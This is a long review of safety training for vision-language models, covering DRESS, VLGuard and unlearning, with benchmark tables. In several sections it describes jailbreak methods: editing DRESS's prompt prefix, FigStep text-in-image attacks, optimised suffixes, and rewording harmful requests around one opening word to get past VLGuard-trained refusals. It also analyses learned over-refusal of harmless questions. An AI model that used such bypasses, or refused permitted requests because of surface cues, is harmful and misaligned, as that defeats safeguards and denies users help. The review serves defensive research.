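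*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) raises a different objection, that methods like this treat feedback as a goal and don't use it to find the faulty part of a bad answer. In the dog example, the critique mentions the ball, but the loss raises the probability of "ball" and "dogs" in the same way, given that critique. The model has to learn the connection between the critique and "ball" by comparing many examples.

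All this suggests that DRESS can produce both safe and harmful answers, and that the prefix selects between them. Someone with the weights could replace "excellent" with "bad" in the prefix. Chen and colleagues report no test of this, but the maths result makes it likely that harmful answers would become more common. DRESS is a model-level defence, but it depends partly on the prefix, which is outside the weights. Users who can only type questions into a hosted version could not remove the prefix, because the developer would add it.

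Leaving the prefix out might also change DRESS's behaviour. To explain a loss of general ability in models trained with labels, Korbak conjectures in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) that text without labels is unfamiliar to them. A newer method, described in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), avoids relying on a prefix. The model writes a draft, receives a comment and writes a refined answer, and training then also improves the answers it gives without a comment in the prompt.

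### Praise for needless refusals

The reweighting formula also shows how a critic could cause over-refusal. For example, the starting model might refuse a harmless question about kitchen knives 20% of the time. A critic that checks only for harm would praise refusals and ordinary answers equally, so the refusal rate would stay at 20%. If the critic praised every refusal but only half of the ordinary answers, because it judged talk of blades to be risky, the rate would rise to 33%, and to 50% after one online round.

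Nobody has measured this in DRESS, but Luo and colleagues saw something similar with length. In their online stage, GPT-5-nano sometimes praised answers for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers, which received more of this praise, and the answers became even shorter while training became unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer.

DRESS has no online stage, so it can't get into this loop, but it could still learn the wrong lesson from its data. An "excellent" answer to a VLSafe request is nearly always some kind of refusal, so the model might associate refusal with dangerous-sounding words instead of harmful intent. The everyday questions work against this because their "excellent" answers are full answers, but few of these questions sound dangerous.

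### Inputs that weaken the prefix

A jailbreak is meant to be unlike anything in the safety training, so the link between praise and safe behaviour may not hold when a model faces one. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that drew out bad text. For toxicity and personal information, the models trained with labels still did up to ten times better than ordinary models. But the label-trained models' output got worse in every round, with no sign of levelling off.

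They also compared using labels throughout pretraining with adding them only in fine-tuning, as DRESS does. The model fine-tuned with labels leaked as much personal information after one round of attack as the model pretrained with them did after ten. These models had 124 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of DRESS's language model, so the exact gap may not carry over to DRESS.

A larger and more recent test points to the same conclusion. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text models to express a chosen concept in their replies, then attacked them by adding text to the prompt to suppress that concept. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, to follow either an instruction or a list of features with levels, placed in the prompt. They also built Mancelle-3B, which receives the control signal through a separate channel that the text cannot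 alter.

| Where the control signal is | Effect left after an automated prompt search | Concepts suppressed by a trained attacker | Effect left after direct optimisation of input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| List of levels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |
| Separate channel (two versions) | 88–92% | 2 of 37 and 1 of 33 | 81–92% |

Mancelle-3B also had different pretraining, but a smaller experiment with matched models gave the same ordering. The study did not involve refusals or images, but DRESS's prefix is a label in the prompt, much like the list of levels. The prefix shares the model's input with the user's question and the image.

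The last column may be the most relevant to a VLM, because an attacker who computes changes to an image's pixels is also optimising vectors that enter the language model, though with less freedom than Castillo and colleagues allowed. Training with photos should make DRESS's prefix more reliable on ordinary images than a label learned from text alone. Neither point has been tested directly.

### Wrong comments

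Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of verbal feedback methods, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. They add that no theory yet shows when verbal feedback is guaranteed to improve a model.

In DRESS, a wrong critique during training does limited damage. The worst case is GPT-4 calling a harmful answer "excellent", because DRESS is then trained to give that answer under the same label it uses with the public. The 5% in the worked example is this kind of mistake, and it accounts for all of the remaining compliance.

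Wrong suggestions from a user could be more dangerous. DRESS learned to revise from GPT-4's constructive advice, and its training included no examples of advice it should reject. If a user answered a refusal with a "suggestion" to be more specific or less cautious, DRESS's skill at revising might work against its safety training. This is an inference from the training data, because Chen and colleagues' multi-turn tests used only constructive feedback, which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote with access to a reference answer.

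## DRESS: what its tests show

Chen and colleagues tested DRESS against six other VLMs. DRESS had the best overall helpfulness scores and came second at visual question answering. It also had the highest safe rate on harmful requests, by a large margin, but it was the only one of the seven trained on requests like those in the test, so the results don't show how much of that lead comes from written feedback.

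### The harmlessness test

Each model answered the 1,110 requests in VLSafe's test set, which pair an openly harmful request with an ordinary photo. GPT-4 then read the request and the answer, without the photo, and gave three yes-or-no scores. An answer was relevant if it was informative and addressed the request, safe if it contained nothing harmful, and persuasive if it would discourage the user from going ahead. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

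| Model | Language model inside | Relevance | Safety | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRESS | Vicuna-13B | 100.0 | 88.56 | 91.98 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 100.0 | 75.05 | 74.14 |
| LLaVA | LLaMA-13B | 99.19 | 38.20 | 73.42 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B | 99.19 | 30.63 | 71.71 |
| LLaVA-HF | Vicuna-13B | 100.0 | 20.00 | 46.81 |
| BLIP-2 | T5-XXL | 41.08 | 12.61 | 40.27 |
| mPLUG-Owl | LLaMA-7B | 99.91 | 10.72 | 43.96 |

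In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to train cats to attack people. Earlier models offered specific tips, while DRESS declined and argued against the idea.

On 1,110 requests, DRESS gave 127 unsafe answers and MiniGPT-4, the best earlier model, gave 277. The margin of error on each model's share of safe answers is two to three percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

The paper's abstract puts the improvement in harmlessness at 21.03%. This is the mean of two relative gains over MiniGPT-4, one for safety and one for persuasiveness:

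$$\frac{88.56}{75.05} - 1 = 18.00\% \qquad \frac{91.98}{74.14} - 1 = 24.06\% \qquad \frac{18.00\% + 24.06\%}{2} = 21.03\%$$

The figure is easy to misread. The safe rate rose by 13.51 percentage points, and the number of unsafe answers fell by 54%.

Of the two scores in the average, persuasiveness is the less trustworthy. An answer that helps with something harmful should rarely count as discouraging it, yet LLaVA had 815 persuasive answers and only 424 safe ones. At least 391 of its persuasive answers were therefore unsafe, and the same subtraction gives at least 38 for DRESS. Perhaps these answers combined harmful advice with a warning, or perhaps GPT-4 sometimes gave credit for persuasive writing of any kind.

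A better measure would be the share of answers that were both safe and persuasive, which Chen and colleagues don't report. Based on the separate scores, that share must be between 80.5% and 88.6% for DRESS and between 49.2% and 74.1% for MiniGPT-4, so DRESS is ahead wherever the true values fall in those ranges.

GPT-4 had also written the comments that DRESS trained on. DRESS could therefore have learned to give answers that GPT-4 judges harmless, including harmful ones that GPT-4 misses. As a check, human annotators judged 300 answers from the harmlessness test, and GPT-4's verdicts had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.98 against theirs. The paper doesn't say which verdict counts as positive. If it is "safe", the annotators found about 9% of the answers that GPT-4 had judged safe to be harmful. At that rate, nearly 90 of the 983 DRESS answers that GPT-4 judged safe would be harmful.

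If GPT-4 was equally lenient with every model, the comparison would be little affected. But it may have been more lenient with DRESS than with the others, and the check can't rule this out because it doesn't include figures for individual models.

### Safety data or written feedback?

DRESS had trained on all 4,764 VLSafe training items, which closely resemble the test items, while the other six models had trained on none of them. This gave DRESS a large advantage whether or not the feedback helped.

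DRESS may also have had good answers to copy. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the published training set as 4,764 malicious requests, each with a harmless response. If DRESS used these responses, its SFT stage was ordinary safety training, and each safety example in the feedback stage ended with another ready-made safe answer. The 88.56% could then have come from the safe answers, the score words, or GPT-4's comments.

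Training on safe answers alone, without written feedback, might explain DRESS's safe rate of 88.56%. Hu and colleagues found that on test sets where the text reveals the harm, as it does in VLSafe, simple safety training on text alone worked as well as safety training with images. Their experiments didn't include DRESS, so this doesn't prove that plain SFT would have matched it, but it does make the result weak evidence for written feedback.

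Safe rates can also differ widely for reasons unrelated to VLSafe. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-HF all use Vicuna-13B, as DRESS does, and none had VLSafe data. Their safe rates were 75.05%, 30.63% and 20.00%. How their developers added and trained the visual part must account for much of this 55-point spread, which is four times DRESS's lead over MiniGPT-4.

LLaVA-HF is the most relevant of the three because its developers also trained it on feedback, turning human preferences into a numerical reward. It came fifth of seven. Feedback alone clearly doesn't make a VLM safe, and its subject probably matters more than whether it consists of scores or sentences.

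The most useful missing number is the safe rate of DRESS-ft, the version before the feedback stage. It had already trained on 1,764 VLSafe requests, so it might have scored 40% or 85%. Even that number would not isolate the comments, because the feedback stage also added 3,000 more requests and their scores. A full answer would take four comparisons on the VLSafe test set:

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
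|---|---|
| DRESS-ft with and without its 1,764 safety examples | The effect of the first safe answers |
| DRESS-ft before and after SFT on safe answers to the other 3,000 requests | The effect of more safe answers |
| That model and one that also trains on the poor answers, with score words | The effect of scores |
| The score-only model and the full DRESS | The effect of written comments |

Chen and colleagues report none of these. They ran an ablation study, removing parts of the training one at a time, but they tested the resulting models only on ordinary questions. They say more GPT-4 judgments would have been too expensive.

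### What feedback added on ordinary questions

The ablations used LLaVA Eval, which has three categories of questions about everyday photos. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference and scored it out of ten. The paper reports these scores multiplied by ten.

| Version | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRESS | 77.67 | 61.33 | 84.27 | 74.42 |
| Without refinement feedback | 77.14 | 60.18 | 83.10 | 73.47 |
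| Without critiques | 76.93 | 59.50 | 79.12 | 71.59 |
| Without the feedback stage (DRESS-ft) | 72.17 | 56.33 | 81.66 | 70.05 |

The feedback stage raised the average by 4.37 points. Without critiques, the gain shrank to 1.54 points, so the critiques account for about two thirds of it. This is the best evidence in the paper that written comments add something to scores. (Chen and colleagues describe the version without critiques as using only scores, which leaves it unclear whether it kept the suggestions.)

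Removing the critiques hurt reasoning most, lowering its score by about five points to 79.12, below its level before the feedback stage. Training on numerical feedback alone seems to have made reasoning worse, although adding critiques to that feedback improved it. This may be because a low rating for a long chain of reasoning doesn't show which step failed, whereas even a seven-word critique may identify it.

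Refinement feedback added 0.95 points, which may be noise. Another table in the paper lists the full DRESS's average as 74.70 instead of 74.42, because its description score is 62.17 there and 61.33 here. If a second evaluation of the same model can change one category by 0.84 points, a difference of about one point means little. Refinement feedback is also mainly meant to help DRESS revise its answers, and this test measured only first answers.

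Two more versions were each trained on comments about only one quality. The average was 73.88 with helpfulness comments alone and 73.23 with honesty comments alone, so either set gave most of the benefit. No version had the harmlessness comments removed, so their effect on ordinary questions is also unknown.

The paper doesn't explain where the safety critiques came from or how detailed they were, so we can't assume that critiques also account for two thirds of any safety gain.

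### Helpfulness compared with other models

DRESS averaged 74.70 on LLaVA Eval, slightly higher than InstructBLIP (72.64) and LLaVA-HF (71.98), though LLaVA-HF did slightly better on reasoning questions. The benchmark's questions are similar to DRESS's training data, and GPT-4 again both wrote the comments and judged the answers.

For helpfulness, though, people rated each model's answers, and they also scored DRESS above InstructBLIP. On LLaVA Eval, they gave DRESS 69.82, InstructBLIP 67.38 and GPT-4V 75.19. The circularity problem is therefore less serious for helpfulness than for safety.

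LLaVA Bench is a harder set, with memes, paintings and sketches as well as photos. DRESS scored 26.45 for helpfulness, ahead of MiniGPT-4's 24.17, but its accuracy score of 20.12 was no better than that of several other models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that external feedback doesn't improve a model's basic ability to understand images. DRESS seems to have learned to give more relevant and detailed answers without understanding images any better.

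The paper's headline 9.76% gain in helpfulness seems to be the mean of DRESS's relative gains over InstructBLIP on the two sets, 2.84% and 16.67%. Another earlier model scored higher than InstructBLIP on LLaVA Bench, and the mean gain over the best earlier model on each set would be about 6.1%.

### Visual ability and refusals

To check for capability loss, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of three standard visual question answering sets. The questions in VQAv2 and GQA are mostly about details in the picture, while those in OK-VQA also require outside knowledge. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether each answer matched the reference answers.

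| Model | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 69.4 | 61.9 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| DRESS | 62.8 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-HF | 62.6 | 70.5 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| DRESS without the captioning term | 59.1 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 56.0 |

Including the captioning term in the loss raised scores by 7.2 points on average, and by nearly nine on OK-VQA and GQA. This suggests that training on feedback alone would have damaged DRESS's ability to answer questions about images.

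The table doesn't show whether the captioning term prevented all of the damage, because it leaves out DRESS-ft's score on the same questions. DRESS averaged 63, which would be no loss if DRESS-ft scored the same, but a five-point loss if DRESS-ft scored 68. Chen and colleagues write that this test was meant to make sure the model had kept its abilities after the feedback stage, so DRESS-ft's score is the most important one to compare against.

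The paper has no test for over-refusal either. DRESS can't be refusing everything, since that would have ruined its scores on LLaVA Eval and visual question answering. But those questions are about everyday scenes and rarely sound dangerous, so the scores don't show how DRESS would respond to a harmless question about kitchen knives, medicines or a violent film.

The harmlessness test rewards answers that discourage the user, and it contains only requests that should be discouraged. A model that also discouraged users with harmless requests could therefore get a perfect score. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that two later defences with near-perfect results on harmful test sets often refused to describe harmless pictures.

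### Invented objects and revised answers

To test honesty, Chen and colleagues had each model caption 2,000 COCO images and counted the objects it mentioned that COCO's human annotators had not recorded. They used two instructions, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description.

With the first instruction, 3.30% of DRESS's captions contained at least one invented object, compared with 3.45% for InstructBLIP and 31.10% for LLaVA. With the second, the rates were 9.84%, 14.48% and 61.50%. BLIP-2, which had no instruction training, did better than DRESS on the second, at 3.50%.

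DRESS invents fewer objects than most instruction-following models, but its advantage over the best of them is small for short captions. The test also closely resembles DRESS's training, because it compares captions with COCO's annotations much as GPT-4 did when judging the honesty of answers.

The multi-turn test measured whether a model could use advice. For up to four turns, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 compared the model's answer with a reference answer and suggested improvements. Only DRESS's answers kept improving. Some of that improvement may have come from suggestions that revealed parts of the reference answer, but the other models received suggestions too and didn't benefit, so the refinement feedback probably did teach DRESS to revise. All the questions came from LLaVA Eval, so the test doesn't show whether DRESS can repair an unsafe answer.

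### Whether DRESS is a jailbreak defence

Two surveys classify DRESS as a defence against jailbreaks. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among defences that fine-tune the model, and says that such methods reduce risk, particularly from attacks that place harmful content in an image. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), by a different group of Chen and colleagues, uses the same category and makes a similar claim about attacks that involve images.

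The category is reasonable, since DRESS's safety training changes the model's weights. Nothing in the DRESS paper supports the claim about images. In its safety test, every harmful request is in the typed text, and the photo is harmless. Chen and colleagues did not test harmful words inside a picture, computed changes to pixels, or images and texts that are harmful only when combined.

Both surveys also misdescribe the method. Jin and colleagues write that DRESS improves "the alignment and interaction between the textual and visual modalities", but in the DRESS paper, alignment means agreement with human preferences and interaction means conversation over several turns. The 2026 survey describes DRESS as supplying criticism during conversations, but GPT-4 supplied it for training. Neither survey cites a test result in its account of DRESS, and a reader relying on them would probably think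 that DRESS had shown some resistance to image-based attacks.

Results for other models show why VLSafe can't stand in for a test of such attacks. Guo and colleagues measured how often six VLMs complied with the requests in VLSafe and in FigStep, where the harmful text is inside the image:

| Model | Attack success on VLSafe | Attack success on FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 15.41% | 50.2% |
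| InternVL2-8B | 25.41% | 45.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 46.94% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.46% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.28% | 65.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.47% | 53.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B did best on VLSafe, where its rate of unsafe answers was only about four percentage points above DRESS's 11.44%, but it still complied with half of the FigStep requests. Qwen2-VL-7B did much worse on VLSafe but best on FigStep.

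DRESS might do better on FigStep than the Mistral model did. Its refusals could carry over to words in an image if it can read them well enough. Li and colleagues think something similar happens in newer models, which refuse more often when the harmful content of an image is readable text.

There is less reason to expect this for images that are dangerous without containing any words. Hu and colleagues found that on VLSBench, where the text doesn't reveal the harm, safety training with text alone did worse than training with images and text together. DRESS was trained with images, but VLSafe's photos are harmless, so it could learn little from them about dangerous ones.

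### Later results on VLSafe

All published results for DRESS itself appear to come from its developers, but other groups have used VLSafe. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), a paper about a defence that converts images into text, took 264 of its 500 examples of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses to the VLSafe test set, according to its appendix. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) used VLSafe as one of four harmful test sets.

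Published rates of unsafe answers on VLSafe vary widely for the same model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Guo and colleagues report 58.28%, while *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures are 49.46% and 20.0%, respectively. Guo and colleagues list 3,000 items in VLSafe, whereas the test set has 1,110, which may explain part of the difference.

The judging method could explain more of it. Guo and colleagues found that two common methods, a search for refusal phrases and a safety classifier called Llama Guard, agreed about as often as expected by chance. They also made a model appear safer by instructing it to add an apology after answering. The judge used for DRESS evaluates the whole answer, so this trick should be less effective on it. Still, DRESS's 88.56% can be compared only with the other numbers in its own table.

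Small changes to the prompt also have large effects on VLSafe results. Nguyen and colleagues added an emotional remark to each request, and without any training the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 45.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 20.0% to 7.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The drop for LLaVA is about twice DRESS's lead over MiniGPT-4, although the comparison is rough because the judges were different.

The kind of attack in VLSafe is much less of a problem for recent models. Li and colleagues tested ten VLMs with direct harmful requests paired with ordinary COCO photos, as in VLSafe. Nine refused more than 90% of the requests, and the tenth, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused 77.3%. The choice of requests probably inflates these rates somewhat. Li and colleagues didn't investigate which training produced the refusals, so their results are not evidence for or against written feedback.

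## VLGuard: training on safe answers without feedback

DRESS learned from safe answers, score words and critiques together, and without an ablation, their effects can't be separated. VLGuard is a simpler alternative, a safety dataset of images, requests and good answers to copy. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs on about 3,000 such examples and brought attack success close to zero on several tests. Later work found that much of this protection depended on how a request was worded.

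### The dataset

Zong and colleagues took 2,000 training images from five existing collections: Flickr photos labelled private or public, hateful memes, political memes, pictures of objects such as weapons and alcohol, and misleading advertisements. GPT-4V judged whether each image was harmful. If it was, GPT-4V wrote one request about it and a refusal. If not, it wrote a harmless question with an ordinary answer, and also a harmful request with a refusal. The result is 2,000 refusals and roughly 1,000 ordinary answers, in four categories of harm (privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech) with nine subcategories. (The paper's text counts 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones, while its table has these numbers the other way round. The subcategories add up to 1,023 harmful images, so the table is probably right.)

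VLGuard covers more than VLSafe, where all the photos are harmless. In about half of VLGuard, the image itself is harmful. Each harmless photo appears once with a refusal and once with an ordinary answer, so a model can't learn to refuse from the photo alone.

VLGuard contains no comments on a model's answers, but its refusals give reasons, because GPT-4V was prompted to reject each request and explain why. The refusals average 49 words for harmless photos and between 64 and 94 words, depending on the subcategory, for harmful images. In one example, the user asks the model to follow medical advice shown in a picture. The answer apologises, declines, and explains that treatment based on unverified advice can be dangerous. The model learns to write such explanations as part of its answer. A DRESS critique describes an answer that the model wrote itself, and the model reads the critique but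 never has to produce it.

### Adding the data after training or during it

Post-hoc fine-tuning starts from a finished VLM and trains it on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples drawn from the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the full set of ordinary examples and repeats the whole fine-tuning stage. VLGuard makes up only 0.3% of the data for LLaVA and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2. Mixed fine-tuning takes more compute if the model is already finished, but adds almost none for a developer who was going to run that stage anyway.

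These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when Zong and colleagues updated all the weights of its language model:

| Share of requests answered | Before | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text requests (AdvBench) | 6.45% | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| The same requests with a jailbreak phrase added | 78.27% | 13.08% | 10.58% |
| Harmful text inside the image (FigStep) | 90.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Harmful requests about harmless photos (VLGuard) | 87.46% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
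| Requests about harmful images (VLGuard) | 72.62% | 0.23% | 0.90% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 91.20% | 80.80% | 82.40% |

The FigStep result is the most impressive because FigStep was not part of the training data, and nobody has reported testing DRESS against this kind of attack. Training on text-only safety data worked much less well, leaving the attack success rate on FigStep at 87%. A later study reduced it to 3.6% with a different text dataset and a larger LLaVA, so text-only training does not always fail against FigStep. MiniGPT-v2 improved less than LLaVA and still answered 10% to 12% of the requests about harmful images.

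Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method is crude and favours a model that has only learned to say "I'm sorry". But Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave similar results here, with FigStep's attack success rate falling from 88.8% to zero.

The VLGuard paper also tests whether the training carries over to new kinds of harm. A model trained without any privacy examples still refused all the harmful privacy images. The paper interprets this as generalisation, but a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a VLGuard image would do the same.

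### What "almost no cost" meant

The title refers to both computing time and ordinary ability. With mixed training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on two visual question answering sets, ScienceQA and VizWiz, rose from 61.42 to 62.63. Human evaluators who didn't know which model was which preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless VLGuard questions 42% to 55% of the time, which is close to even, although each comparison used only 30 questions. All of these results come from three models from 2023, MiniGPT-v2 and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

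The last row of the table shows a drawback of post-hoc training. LLaVA declined about 26 more of XSTest's 250 harmless questions than before. It still answered more of them than Vicuna, the language model it was built on, which had answered only 74%.

The 5,000 ordinary examples prevented a much larger loss of helpfulness. Without them, the share of harmless XSTest questions that LLaVA answered fell to 41.6%. Its average on the two visual question answering sets was 61.57, as good as before, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the loss. The ordinary examples didn't need to contain images, since 5,000 text-only instructions restored the rate to 81.1%.

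Newer models paid more. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, applied VLGuard to Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They also made a second version in which a large VLM rewrote the answers to the harmful examples, so that each began by working out why the input was unsafe and then gave a safe response. Attack success on FigStep was below 1% with either version. The other results differed a lot:

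| Model and training | MMMU | Questions about several images | MSSBench, safe situations | MSSBench, unsafe situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00 | 62.90 | 99.23 | 4.98 |
| with VLGuard | 41.56 | 45.79 | 64.37 | 62.07 |
| with rewritten answers | 44.67 | 61.75 | 91.19 | 22.99 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 54.33 | 60.70 | 99.67 | 3.00 |
| with VLGuard | 52.67 | 58.68 | 63.33 | 60.33 |
| with rewritten answers | 52.89 | 59.67 | 88.33 | 35.44 |

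Qwen2-VL lost 17 points on questions that involve several images. Ding and colleagues found that most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry", so much of the apparent capability loss was over-refusal. They describe the training set as VLGuard alone, a third of it harmless, and don't mention the 5,000 extra examples. If they left those out, their figures overstate how much the original recipe lowers scores.

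Both models improved on MSSBench's unsafe situations, but they also started to refuse in safe ones. When Ding and colleagues replaced the photos for the safe questions with a plain white image, Qwen2-VL refused 42% of them, compared with 33% with the real photo and 18% with no image. The model had partly learned to refuse because an image was present. Newer commercial models have a similar weakness without any added defence. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image caused extra refusals, which persisted even when the prompt told the model to disregard the image.

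### One changed word

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), a group unconnected with DRESS, investigated in *Safety Mirage* what VLGuard-trained models had learned to recognise. They first counted the opening words of the training questions. One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, and another opening word appeared only in harmful requests. Neither word has anything to do with harm, and a user can easily swap one for the other without changing the meaning of the request.

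SFT doesn't discourage a model from relying on such a pattern. The model can lower its loss by using any feature of the input that predicts whether the right answer is a refusal, and the first word of a question is much easier to detect than the intention behind it. Chen, Yao and colleagues call the resulting link between the first word and refusal a spurious correlation.

To test for it, they reworded harmful requests from VLGuard's test set so that each opened with the word associated with ordinary answers. The mixed version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had given harmful answers to 0.23% of the original requests. With one rewording per request, the rate rose to between 25% and 29%. With three, counting any harmful answer among the three as a success, it was 55%, and with more attempts it approached 90%. Rewordings without that word stayed ineffective, so more attempts alone don't explain the rise.

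The reverse change, starting harmless questions with the word from the harmful requests, had an even larger effect and raised the refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. The original LLaVA refused 0.36% of the harmless questions with either wording, so VLGuard training had created this sensitivity to the first word.

Several further checks support the explanation:

- Hiding the opening word of a reworded harmful request from the model made a refusal much more likely, and hiding the other word in a harmless question made one less likely.
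- Blurring the image, adding noise or shifting its colours changed the results by about a point, so the shortcut is in the text.
- A suffix that the researchers computed by optimisation raised harmful answers only to 5.54%. (They optimised it on the original LLaVA with a single image and request, so a more determined attacker might do better.)
- Models trained on SPA-VL, a different safety dataset, had shortcuts as well, but with different words. The question word that unlocked the VLGuard models made a SPA-VL model refuse, doubling its needless refusals from about 39% to 79%.

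The SPA-VL model learned through reinforcement learning from preferences, so reward-based training is not immune either. This study lacks the direct test, which would be to balance the opening words in VLGuard, retrain and see whether the effect disappears.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran an experiment of this type on text-only models. They trained a model on 256 harmful requests whose answers explained the danger without a stock refusal phrase. In five variants, they added the phrase only to answers where the request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". Each of the five models then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four models still answered at least 88% of the same questions. Some of the drops were small, such as three of 50 questions for "kill".

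"Mirage" slightly overstates what happened to LLaVA, because VLGuard training made the model safer under every condition that Chen, Yao and colleagues tested. The same rewording that brought the fine-tuned model to 55% brought the original LLaVA to 90%. On FigStep, rewording raised the mixed model from zero to 20%, compared with 86% for the original. But a developer who saw only the 0.23% would badly overestimate the improvement in safety.

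### Unlearning instead of refusing

The remedy that Chen, Yao and colleagues propose is machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Their reasoning is that if a shortcut connects words to refusals, training without refusals leaves nothing for the words to connect to. The general loss is

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

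where $D_u$ is the harmful data to forget, $D_r$ is ordinary data to retain, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. SFT fits this formula too, with $\ell_u$ as the loss for copying refusals. Unlearning replaces that term, and they tried two versions.

Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations for harmful material:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

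Here $x$ is a harmful request joined to a harmful answer, $M_\theta(x)$ gives the activations in a few early layers, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training pulls the activations towards a meaningless direction, so the later layers get no useful information for building an answer. A matching term in $\ell_r$ keeps the activations for ordinary examples at their original values.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on probabilities:

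$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the current model gives the harmful text divided by the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value they used, the loss is 2.31 at the start, 0.75 once the text is ten times less probable, and 0.20 once it is a hundred times less probable. Training therefore pushes the probability down less strongly as the text becomes less probable, which makes this method less likely to wreck the model than one that keeps pushing with the same force.

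For both methods, they found that the usual retain terms were not enough for a VLM, and sometimes the model collapsed. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on LLaVA's own data and VLGuard's harmless examples fixed this. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the mean of four visual question answering tests in the last column, were:

| Training | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded | Mean accuracy |
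|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 64.1% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% | 64.0% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% | 63.3% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% | 62.9% |

Unlearning does slightly worse than SFT on the original requests but far better on the reworded ones, and it lowers accuracy by about a point. Unlearning also transfers better. On SPA-VL's harmless questions, with no rewording, the mixed VLGuard model refused 68.68%, while the RMU model refused 18.11%, close to the original LLaVA's 14.72%.

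However, "safe" answers here include irrelevant ones as well as refusals. Chen, Yao and colleagues sorted the answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant ones, which their instructions to the judge define as vague, poorly written or nonsensical. The mixed VLGuard model refused 99.77% of the time, while the RMU model refused 4.75% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 93.96% of the time. Irrelevant answers keep dangerous instructions from the user, but they give no warning or alternative to somebody who asks a dangerous question out of ignorance. Most of these irrelevant answers would fail the standard of joint success, which requires an answer to be both safe and helpful.

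It also makes the figures for needless refusals hard to interpret. The RMU model rarely refuses anything, so we would expect a low refusal rate on harmless questions even if the training had damaged its answers to them. Measuring how often it gives irrelevant answers to reworded harmless questions would reveal such damage, but the paper reports irrelevant answers only for harmful requests. The accuracy scores show that the training mostly preserved performance on ordinary questions, but those questions don't open with the suspicious word.

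The harmful knowledge may also remain in the model. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026), which presents another unlearning method for VLMs, warns that stronger prompts or unfamiliar combinations of image and text might recover what its method removes. *Safety Mirage* tests only two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

A less drastic remedy is to fix the data. VLGuard already pairs each harmless photo with both a refusal and an ordinary answer, and the same idea works for wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds harmless requests around the innocent phrases that occur in harmful training requests. In text-only models, this reduced over-refusal more than adding general instructions did. The method would keep VLGuard's refusals and their explanations, but nobody appears to have tried it on that dataset.

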